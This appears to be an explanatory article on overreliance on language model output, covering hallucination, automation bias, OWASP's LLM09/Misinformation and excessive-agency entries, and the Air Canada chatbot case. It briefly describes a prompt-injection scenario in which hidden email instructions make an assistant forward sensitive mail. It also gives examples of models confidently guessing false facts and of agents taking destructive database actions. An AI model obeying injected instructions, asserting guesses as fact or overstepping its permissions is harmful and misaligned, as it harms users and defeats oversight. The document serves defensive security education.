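# Overreliance on language model output: unverified code and decisions, and the OWASP category LLM09

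## What it means to rely too much on a language model

Overreliance on a language model means accepting or acting on wrong output because one trusted the model more than its accuracy warranted. For example, a programmer might merge a suggested function that contains a security hole, or a doctor might follow a mistaken diagnosis. Before language models existed, psychologists used the word for too much trust in autopilots and plant controls. In 2023, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, added an entry for overreliance, *LLM09*. It covers people and systems that trust a model's information without confirming it. OWASP uses a separate term, "excessive agency", for a model with too much power to act.

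### Why fluent output can be wrong

In pretraining, developers fit a language model to the statistical patterns of a very large body of text, and in post-training they adjust how it answers. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur across millions of documents, so the model rarely gets them wrong. But many facts follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday, which can't be inferred from their name. If the date appears only once in the training text, or never, the model can still write a well-formed sentence with the wrong date. Researchers call such plausible but unfounded output a hallucination.

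In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a lower bound on such errors. They compared generating text with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, and proved that a pretrained model's error rate in generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. The bound is high for arbitrary facts because the model can sort them little better than chance. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no mistakes.

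Post-training could in principle teach the model to answer "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, more than admitting ignorance does. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the birthday is in autumn.

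Models have some usable information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models estimate fairly well how likely their answers to multiple-choice questions are to be right. But users mostly see the wording of an answer, and the wording itself affects how much they rely on it. In the experiments of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on about 65% of confidently phrased expressions.

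### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later work still builds on, defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but lacks the time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that the reverse also happens. A person may have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway, which is roughly the position of a programmer with forty changes to get through before the evening.

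Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people relied on the advice appropriately. A survey in which developers say they distrust AI-written code is therefore weak evidence of what they merge.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust falls short of it. They add that trust should change noticeably when capability does (resolution) and should attach to particular functions of the machine rather than the whole (specificity). Specificity is hard to achieve with a language model because people use the same chat window for tasks it does very well and tasks it does poorly. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn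 of an illusion of universal competence.

Under some definitions, overreliance is something people do, and it includes delegating a decision that a person should have kept, but not heavy use alone. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, found that most participants checked generated code appropriately even as they increasingly turned to language models for information.

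### Counting the four outcomes

An output is right or wrong, and the user either accepts it or doesn't. The table below shows the resulting outcomes, much as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) does. The table's numbers are for a hypothetical user who receives 100 suggestions, 80 of them right.

| | Accepted | Rejected or corrected | Total |
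|---|---|---|---|
| Output right | 76 (appropriate reliance) | 4 (underreliance) | 80 |
| Output wrong | 14 (overreliance) | 6 (appropriate reliance) | 20 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that were accepted, here 14 / 20 = 70%. The underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that were rejected, here 4 / 80 = 5%.

Overall accuracy would hide most of this. The user dealt properly with 82 suggestions out of 100, but accepting everything unread would have given 80. The overreliance rate isn't enough alone either, because a user can bring it to zero by rejecting every suggestion, including the 80 good ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found this trade-off when it used "forcing functions", such as a compulsory wait before the AI's explanation appears. People accepted fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones.

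Researchers disagree about what counts as overreliance. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first, then saw the AI's advice, then answered again. If a participant starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong, the traditional method counts this as overreliance. A stricter method excludes the case because the participant had no correct judgement to abandon, and counts only participants who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The two methods can therefore give different overreliance rates for the same people.

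With chatbots, it is unclear even what counts as a single instance of reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a user may keep the structure of an answer but discard one of its claims, or absorb a framing over ten turns without ever accepting a particular statement. They suggest measuring how far the final text departs from the model's draft, or whether the user reached the goal. Code is easier to assess than career advice because tests can show that a function is wrong, but a programmer who keeps thirty lines and rewrites two has neither fully accepted nor fully rejected the model's output.

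### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the human tendency to follow an automated recommendation over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Much of the early research on it came from aviation, with other work on ships and industrial process control. Lee and See recount how pilots trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and failed to take over as it flew them into a crash, and how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, refused to use automatic controllers that could have helped them. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the failure to use helpful automation "disuse". They blamed much of the disuse on false alarms.

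In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured the bias in 80 students doing a simulated flight task. Participants used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters set the aid to miss six events and to recommend the wrong response at six others. They told participants that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map never would.

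Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these omission errors, in which the machine gives no warning and the person doesn't notice the event. Commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong directive although better information is available, were even more common. Aided students averaged 3.92 out of six, an overreliance rate of about 65%, and almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong directives. Despite these errors, the aided group did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68 for the unaided group.

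People can rely too much on an aid even when they underestimate its accuracy. The aided students thought the aid's directives were about 82% accurate, when they were actually 94% accurate, yet they still followed the aid in two out of three of the cases where the gauges contradicted it. The students were undergraduates earning course credit, so the size of the effect may be different for pilots carrying passengers.

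Both kinds of error occur in work with language models. A developer who pastes in a flawed function makes a commission error. An omission error occurs when a developer asks a model to review some code and assumes the code is sound because the model reports no problems. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns in its guidance about people who assume that "the AI checked it".

Errors also become harder to notice as they become rarer. The evidence comes from visual search experiments, a laboratory version of screening baggage or reading mammograms, in which researchers vary how often a target appears and count the misses. Miss rates rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets become rare and nothing else changes, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which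 the miss rate quadrupled when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%, and notes that trained radiologists and security officers are also affected.

Caruso and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to a shift in the decision threshold, not to worse eyesight: people who expect to find nothing demand more evidence before they report something. A leading account adds a second threshold, for giving up the search. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on drifting attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people looked for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials. Either explanation could plausibly apply to someone reading the fortieth correct function of the day, but the percentages from visual search may not carry over, because a bug in a program may have no distinctive look.

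### When a check is worth its cost

Verification is any check, by a person or a tool, that could have revealed an error before the output was used. It takes time and money, so skipping it is not always a mistake. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that the check catches the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of checking.

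Suppose a check costs $100 per output and catches 60% of errors, each of which would cost $50,000. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $600 per output, six times its cost. If 0.1% are wrong, it saves only $30, so the user is better off skipping it. The check breaks even when one output in 300 is wrong.

A user who knows that the error rate is 0.1% and skips the check will occasionally use a wrong output. The overreliance rate counts that as a failure, even though the decision to skip the check was sound. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes this criticism of measures based only on outcomes, which cannot distinguish rational reliance from blind compliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a fairer benchmark, which is the best result anyone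 could get by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's recommendation.

Trust becomes unrealistic when the user does not know the error rate p or underestimates it. Someone who believes p is 0.1% when it is actually 2% loses a net $500, on average, for each check they skip. The mistake tends to persist because a person who never checks sees few of the errors that would correct the estimate. Checking a random sample of outputs can correct it with little effort, and is useful even when a single check would not be worthwhile on its own.

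There is some evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, at least roughly. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Overreliance fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers and when the AI's explanations were easier to check. Explanations also reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made no difference on easy ones. They conclude that overreliance is more a strategic choice than an inevitable bias. Skitka's students fit that account less well, since they could have checked the gauges on the same screen with a glance. The maze studies also differ from work in that the person who skips the check bears the loss. At work the loss often falls on a client or a patient, and a user who counts only their own share of it will check too little.

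Better models change every term in the sum. Suppose a new model cuts p from 2% to 0.1% and all else stays the same. With the old model, a sensible user paid $100 for each check and lost another $400 on average to errors the check missed. With the new model, the user is right to rely on it more and skip the check, because unchecked errors cost $50 on average, which is less than the check itself.

As models improve, d and L may change too. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a more capable model's errors are harder to detect because its output is more convincing, which lowers d. At p = 0.5%, the check in the example is worth $150. If d halves to 0.3, the check is worth $75, less than its $100 cost, while unchecked errors still cost an average of $250 per output. The user then needs a better or cheaper check. An automated test that costs $10 and catches 60% of errors is worth running even at p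 = 0.1%. Users also give larger tasks to a model that has worked well for them, which raises L. If L is $5 million and d is 0.6, the $100 check is worth $3,000 even at p = 0.1%.

By then the user may have stopped thinking about p. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of failure. A user who treats a 99.9% reliable model as perfect still makes the right decision about checking its output when an error would cost $50,000, but when an error would cost $5 million, the user skips a check worth thirty times its price.

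## The OWASP entry from 2023 to 2026

OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* ranks the ten security risks its compilers consider most serious in software built on large language models (LLMs). It follows the format of OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Hundreds of security practitioners contribute through OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which had more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn by September 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Companies that sell AI security products sponsor the project. Steve Wilson, who founded the list and co-led its 2026 edition, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. In *The hardest AI security problems*, Constantin (2026) advises readers to keep both roles in mind when they read what Wilson writes about the list.

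The table shows the three editions.

| Rank | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| 4 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| 5 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
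| 6 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| 7 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | **Misinformation** |
| 8 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| 9 | **Overreliance** | **Misinformation** | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| 10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

Prompt injection, first in every edition, is input that makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend.

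### Overreliance in the 2023 edition

In the first version of the 2023 text, OWASP defined overreliance as depending on language models for decisions or content "without sufficient oversight". A newspaper that printed a model's articles unread would meet that definition even if every article were correct. Under OWASP's later wording, overreliance required the model to give wrong information in an authoritative manner, and the harm came when "people or systems" trusted it without confirmation.

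OWASP put some of the responsibility on suppliers, even though the heading "Overreliance" described the user's conduct. One example in the first version was a provider that failed to tell its users about the risks. An example in the revised version was a system that misled a user with a confidently worded wrong answer because its designers had left out proper checks.

OWASP gave four scenarios:

- A news organisation relies heavily on a model to write articles, and a malicious actor feeds the model misleading material.
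- A model plagiarises without anyone intending it, which damages trust in the organisation that publishes the text.
- A software team accepts suggestions with insecure default settings.
- A developer installs a package that the model invented and that turns out to be malicious.

The first and last of these involve attackers. The plagiarism scenario fits the revised definition poorly because a copied passage can be accurate.

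Two of the eight countermeasures only improve the model's output. One is to fine-tune the model for a particular field or supply it with relevant material, and the other is to divide a complex task among several agents. Both should reduce the number of errors, but neither gives the user a reason to look for the errors that remain. Someone who accepts everything has an overreliance rate of 100% whether 20 outputs in a hundred are wrong or only five. Going from 20 to five still prevents 15 errors, although it may also persuade the user that checking is unnecessary.

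OWASP also recommended automatic validation against known facts, which can catch an error even when the user trusts the model. Comparing several answers to the same prompt can also catch errors, unless the model repeats the same one every time. A comparison would have shown that DeepSeek-V3 was guessing Kalai's birthday, because its answers were all different.

OWASP's remaining advice to organisations was to review outputs regularly, cross-check them against trusted sources, explain the model's limits, design interfaces that encourage careful use and set rules for secure coding. Warnings about the model's limits are probably the weakest of these measures. Skitka's students were warned that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong directives. A rule that every code change must pass certain tests is more dependable, because it applies even when the programmer feels sure of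 the code.

In terms of the checking formula, the eight measures reduce the chance of an error (p), improve the chance of catching it (d) or reduce the effort of checking (c), but none limits the loss (L) after someone has accepted a wrong output.

### Misinformation in the 2025 edition

For the 2025 edition, OWASP kept the number LLM09 but renamed the entry *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*. OWASP now defines the vulnerability as false or misleading output that appears credible. It calls overreliance "a related issue" that makes the harm worse when users trust the output too much and fail to verify it.

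The change makes the risk easier to measure, because an operator can ask a chatbot a thousand questions and count the wrong answers, but will rarely find out how many customers believed them. The new heading also directs attention to the company that chose the model and can test it. OWASP added a scenario in which a company offers a medical chatbot without making sure it is accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit, all without an attacker. The entry covers biased and incomplete output as well as invented facts.

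The error rate of a model's output can't explain why the same model does more damage in one place than in another. Suppose two firms use a coding model that gets 2% of functions wrong. One firm tests every function and the other merges them unread. Both receive the same amount of misinformation, and the second has more faulty code in its product only because it didn't check what it merged.

The 2025 definition of overreliance is also narrower, since it refers only to "users", while the 2023 text referred to people or systems. It also doesn't cover some kinds of misplaced trust. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre points out that people may assume the AI checked something when it did not, which can happen even if the model wrote nothing false. The first 2023 definition would have covered this because it emphasized missing oversight.

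OWASP changed the countermeasures less than it changed the heading. It dropped its advice to compare several answers and to divide tasks among agents. It put retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, at the top of the new list. It also called for training, including training human reviewers not to over-rely on the output they check.

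### The 2026 edition

OWASP's page for the 2026 edition is dated 3 August 2026. Misinformation is now LLM07 and covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence "a human decision, automated workflow or an agent action", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This definition again includes the systems that the 2025 wording left out, and adds agents, which are models whose output carries out actions through connected tools.

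Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives an example of how an error spreads. A company asks an assistant to examine its code and file a ticket for anything that looks broken. The assistant invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an on-call engineer spends three hours looking for a fault that does not exist. The engineer is right to check, but the company still loses those hours.

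The project leaders' main advice in this edition is to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs that an organisation can set firm permissions even when the model is unpredictable. This approach addresses the loss L, which the 2023 countermeasures ignored, but it suits misinformation less well than most of the other entries. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, observes that a summariser can invent a passage without special permissions or tools, and that the invention does harm as soon as someone believes it. Restricting the summariser's access to a database would not help. For misinformation, OWASP recommends grounding answers in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before a person or system acts on them.

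LLM09 now refers to vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in the stores of numerically encoded text that applications search to find material for a model. An undated reference to "LLM09" can therefore mean overreliance, misinformation or these weaknesses. Indusface's *OWASP LLM09* (2025), for instance, is about misinformation. OWASP's website was also out of date for a while. On 12 August 2026, Eric found that its main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition and described it as the latest.

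Some press reports also give a wrong order for 2026. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* puts misinformation eighth and output handling sixth in its table, although its text has output handling falling to tenth. The order above matches Eric's, which he checked against OWASP's PDF, and the one in the summary SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP.

### What the votes and incidents show

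Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project leaders also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. They built classifiers to sort the incidents into categories, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to be sorted. Practitioners' votes supply about 75% of the weight in the ranking and incidents about 25%. The leaders said they kept the vote dominant because a single noisy year of data could otherwise override the practitioners' judgement.

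The vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation. According to Invicti, it ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but would have fallen out of the top ten based on incidents alone.

The weights do not fully explain the published order. If misinformation came ninth in the vote and second in the record, the weighted average of its ranks would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, which fits seventh place. But the same method could put sensitive information disclosure ahead of prompt injection, contrary to the published order. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the record, would score at least 3.5, while sensitive information disclosure would score 2 if it came second in both. The votes and the record agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure, so OWASP probably combined something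 finer than ranks, such as vote totals, or adjusted the result by judgement.

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to security teams' efforts to stop it, which mean that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but it makes the incident data hard to interpret. OWASP treats the high count for misinformation as a sign of danger but does not treat the low count for prompt injection as a sign of safety. Records of attempted attacks, including failed ones, would help test the explanation.

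A collection of incidents can show that a failure happens in real use and how it unfolds, but not how often it happens, because nobody has counted the uses that went well. Nobody can calculate an overreliance rate from it either. Of the hypothetical user's 20 wrong outputs, the collection might include some of the 14 the user accepted, but few or none of the six the user caught.

The ranking also depends on the choice of databases. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products, so they would rarely include a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund. A database of AI harms would be more likely to include it. If the project leaders had drawn more records from databases of AI harms, misinformation might have ranked higher even if it occurred no more often. Unreported errors bias its ranking downward, since a wrong figure in an internal forecast may never come to light.

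Classification adds some uncertainty, since an agent that misjudges the state of a database and then deletes it could count as misinformation or as excessive agency. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, Mend.io, which sells tools for checking AI-written code, concludes from the record that the most expensive failures involve no attacker, but a high number of incidents doesn't establish how much they cost.

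The disagreement between the votes and the incidents is still useful. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, said the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm. People whose job is to stop attackers may well underrate a failure that can happen without an attacker.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The first example in OWASP's 2025 entry is a small claims case from British Columbia. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a last-minute flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to Hong and Foster's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, the airline's chatbot said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after flying, and linked to the page on bereavement travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. Employees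 then said the airline did not allow retroactive applications, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Moffatt had also spoken to a representative about the discount, but there was no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and made a note to update it.

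Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what a chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected both arguments in February 2024. The airline had not shown why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another (DWW, *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice*). Rivers found that Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). With interest and fees, the airline had to pay $812.02 (Mondaq, *AI conversations chatbot accountability under scrutiny*).

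By the standard used in most of the experiments, Moffatt would have over-relied on the chatbot, because he accepted a wrong answer. He could also have easily checked it by following the link. If the link would certainly have revealed the mistake, and the time was worth $5 to him, checking was worthwhile as long as the chance of an error was above 5 / 650.88, or about 0.8%. But a customer could reasonably assume a lower chance of error when a company describes its own refund policy on its own website. Negligent misrepresentation in Canadian law also requires that the claimant's reliance was reasonable, so the ruling implies that Moffatt's trust was not excessive.

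The case against Air Canada is stronger. It gave customers the chatbot's answers without taking reasonable care to ensure they were right, and it could have checked them with far less effort than its customers could. If 10,000 customers each spend five minutes comparing the chatbot's answer with the policy page, they spend more than 800 hours in total. An employee who knows the fare rules could check the same answer once for all of them.

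The case therefore supports OWASP's decision to consider more than the user's conduct. Under the 2025 definition, overreliance is the fault of users who fail to verify output, but the tribunal in this case, OWASP's leading example, held that the user did not need to verify it.

The case is less useful as evidence about language models. Moffatt used the chatbot almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Air Canada may well have been running an older kind of program. OWASP also refers to misinformation given to "travelers" and to "operational disruptions", but the tribunal dealt with one traveller and a few hundred dollars.

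Lawyers have also been cautious about the ruling. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the ruling as a small step from earlier law, which already dealt with people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

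### Whether overreliance is a vulnerability

OWASP's 2023 list of vulnerabilities in LLM applications included overreliance, and some readers objected to the label. A critique in the online guide *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* calls it "more a user behavior risk than a technical exploit". In security work, a vulnerability usually means a flaw in a system that an attacker can use and an engineer can fix. For example, an attacker may type a database command into a web form, and an engineer can stop this by making the program treat everything in the form as data. Overreliance often involves no attacker. The same chatbot may be harmless to a customer who checks its answers but cause losses for one who doesn't, and an engineer can't fix the customer's behavior with a patch. Including overreliance also takes up one of only ten places on the list, which leaves out another risk.

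Defenders of the entry can answer that designers know people will make this mistake and can plan for it. Security teams already expect some employees to give away their passwords in phishing attacks, so they require a second proof of identity. Attackers can also exploit trust in a model, for example by publishing malicious packages under names that models tend to invent. And in an automated workflow, there may be no user to blame. If a program sends a model's answer to a payment system unchecked, the missing check is a defect in the program that an engineer can fix.

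The objection is most convincing when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot a question, ignores its warnings and acts on a wrong answer. The supplier can make the model more accurate and the warnings clearer, but it can't check what the person does next. The objection is much less convincing when a company builds a model into its own service, because the company decides which answers to test and what happens to them. OWASP's 2026 text fits the second situation better. Eric reports that it treats misinformation as a failure of the whole system rather than user carelessness.

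That approach makes it harder to describe cases in which the user has a professional duty to check the output. In another of OWASP's 2025 examples, ChatGPT invented legal cases that ended up in court. The chatbot's supplier has no part in preparing a court filing, and the lawyer who signs it can look up every case before the judge sees it. "Overreliance" describes that lawyer's mistake more accurately than "misinformation" does.

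## How overreliance differs from excessive agency

The lawyer who filed invented cases used a chatbot that could only write text, so its output had no effect until the lawyer used it. Developers can also connect a model to extensions, often called tools or plugins, that let it send an email or change a database directly. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause may be a hallucination, a badly written prompt, or instructions an attacker hid in a document the model reads.

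Overreliance is a fault in how people or programs evaluate output, while excessive agency is a fault in what the system can do. Either can occur without the other. Moffatt lost money because of an answer from Air Canada's chatbot, and giving the chatbot fewer permissions would not have prevented that. An email summariser that can delete every file in a company has excessive agency from the day its developers install it, even if its summaries are right for years and nobody trusts them.

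The two faults also require different investigations. An administrator can find excessive agency by listing an agent's permissions and comparing them with those it needs for its job. Measuring overreliance means finding out which outputs were wrong and what people did with them.

### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP lists *excessive functionality* as one of the three root causes of excessive agency. It means that an extension can do things the task doesn't require. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents might choose an extension that can also modify and delete them. The same problem occurs when a team tries an extension, replaces it with a better one and forgets to remove the original.

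*Excessive permissions* concern the account an extension uses to reach other systems. An extension for reading data may connect to a database through an account that can also update, insert and delete records. Even if the extension has no delete function, the database will accept a deletion that an attacker manages to send through it. Another of OWASP's examples is an extension that opens one user's files through an account with access to everyone's.

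*Excessive autonomy* means the system carries out high-impact actions without independent approval. OWASP's example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

To limit excessive agency, OWASP advises developers to give an agent as few extensions as possible, each with as few functions as possible. An application that has to write a file should have an extension for writing files, because one that runs any operating-system command could do almost anything else too. An assistant that recommends products may need to read only the products table, and the database should enforce that limit. An extension that acts for a user should log in as that user with the narrowest access that works. A person should approve high-impact actions, such as publishing a post on social media, before the agent takes them.

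OWASP also warns against letting the model decide whether an action is allowed. The system that receives a request should check it against its own rules every time, a principle known as complete mediation. Then an attacker who fools the model can't delete a table that the database protects. Logging an agent's actions and limiting how many it can take per hour give staff a chance to notice a problem before it grows, though neither prevents excessive agency.

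One of OWASP's scenarios involves all three causes. A personal assistant summarises incoming email through a plugin that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. OWASP suggests three ways to prevent this:

- use a plugin that can only read mail
- log in to the mail service with read-only access
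- make the user review every draft and press "send"

A read-only plugin or login works without the user's attention. Manual review can fail through overreliance because it depends on the user reading the draft email and noticing the strange address.

### Improper output handling

OWASP distinguishes both overreliance and excessive agency from improper output handling, but it has no note that directly distinguishes them from each other. Improper output handling occurs when an application passes model output to another program without validating or sanitising it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives the example of a model that returns JavaScript. If a website inserts that output into a page unchanged, the visitor's browser runs the code. The website can prevent this by encoding the output so that the browser displays it as plain text.

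According to OWASP, improper output handling concerns output before it passes downstream, whereas overreliance concerns "overdependence on the accuracy and appropriateness of LLM outputs". In drawing this distinction, OWASP still treats overreliance as a separate category, although it renamed that entry "Misinformation" in the same edition.

In its entry on excessive agency, OWASP says that improper output handling is about "insufficient scrutiny of LLM outputs". That phrase also describes overreliance, as when a programmer merges unread code, but the two faults need different kinds of scrutiny. A program can make output safe to pass on without checking whether it is true. For instance, a parameterised query keeps the values in a database command apart from the command itself, so a customer's name can't turn into an instruction. But if the model supplies the wrong customer number, the same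 query will delete the wrong customer's record.

OWASP's own scenarios don't always follow this distinction. In one, a chat feature turns plain requests into database queries, a user asks it to delete every table, and the application runs the query without scrutiny. The query does what the user asked, so there is nothing to sanitise. The problem is one of permissions, because the application doesn't limit who can delete tables. In another, a software company's model writes insecure code and invents packages that developers then download. OWASP recommends code review for this. In 2023 it listed almost the same package scenario under overreliance.

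### Two questions and a missing column

OWASP does not provide a test for sorting a particular failure into one class or the other. Two questions, which are not OWASP's, can do most of that work:

- Would a competent check before use have prevented the harm?
- Would narrower functions, permissions or autonomy have prevented it?

A failure is probably overreliance if only checking the output would have prevented it, and it is excessive agency if only limiting what the model could do would have. If either would have been enough, both faults may be present. Whether anyone accepted the output helps to decide this, because a check may have been possible even though nobody trusted the model or knew there was anything to check.

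Both questions need limits. A competent check is one that a skilled person or a suitable tool could have made in the time the stakes justified. Otherwise every error that anyone could have discovered would count as overreliance. The narrower powers must still let the system do its job, because an agent with no powers could not damage a database but could not repair one either.

Suppose a model working on an online shop's customer database writes a change that drops the delivery instructions column, wrongly treating it as unused. The program that prints labels for couriers still reads that column, so when the change runs, the instructions disappear and the program stops working. Anyone who searched the shop's code for the column's name would have found the mistake in a minute.

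The table shows four ways this could happen.

| What happened | Would a check have prevented it? | Would narrower powers have prevented it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer runs the model's change unread | Yes | No | Overreliance |
| An agent proposes the change and a reviewer approves it unread | Yes | No | Overreliance |
| An agent with the write access its job needs runs the change with no approval step | Yes | Yes: less autonomy | Excessive agency, plus overreliance if the designer trusted the model too much to require approval |
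| An agent asked only to describe the database has write access and runs the change | Yes | Yes: read-only access | Excessive agency |

The developer's model had no tools, so its output had no effect on the database until the developer ran it. Some companies don't let a developer change a live database alone, and such a rule might have saved the column. But that rule would have limited what the developer could do, and excessive agency concerns what the model-based system can do.

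The reviewer gave the human approval that OWASP recommends, but did so without reading the change. Removing the agent's write access would only have left the last step to a person, who could have run the same change without reading it.

The agent with no approval step had suitable functions and permissions, since its job was to change the database. But the designer did not require it to get approval before destroying data. Whether anyone over-relied on the agent depends on why the designer left that requirement out.

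Read-only access would have stopped the agent that was supposed to describe the database from changing it, however careless the user was. A check would have stopped the change too, but the user expected a few paragraphs of description and had no reason to look for commands. It would be odd to say that the user relied too much on a change they had never seen. The administrator who granted write access may have trusted the model not to use it, or may just have copied the settings from another project.

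Some failures involve neither overreliance nor excessive agency. Suppose a reviewer searches all the shop's code, finds no use of the column and approves the change, but a courier company's software reads the column through an undocumented connection. The reviewer checked the change competently and the agent had only the access it needed, so neither the review nor the agent's permissions caused the loss, though a backup would reduce it.

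### How much autonomy is too much

The task alone determines whether functions and permissions are excessive. A program that summarises email doesn't need to be able to send it, however good its model is. Whether autonomy is excessive also depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm its errors do, so the designer has to decide how far to trust the model.

Underestimating a model's error rate can cause both overreliance and excessive agency. In the earlier example of the checking formula, the $100 check was worthwhile when 2% of outputs were wrong but not when 0.1% were. Suppose an approval step has the same costs and benefits. A designer who leaves it out because they believe the error rate is 0.1%, when it is really 2%, has over-relied on the model and built a system with excessive autonomy.

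A developer who skips a check today can still read tomorrow's change, but a designer's mistaken decision to skip approval applies to every change until somebody alters the system. If each skipped approval costs the company a net $500 on average, that decision costs it $500,000 over 1,000 changes.

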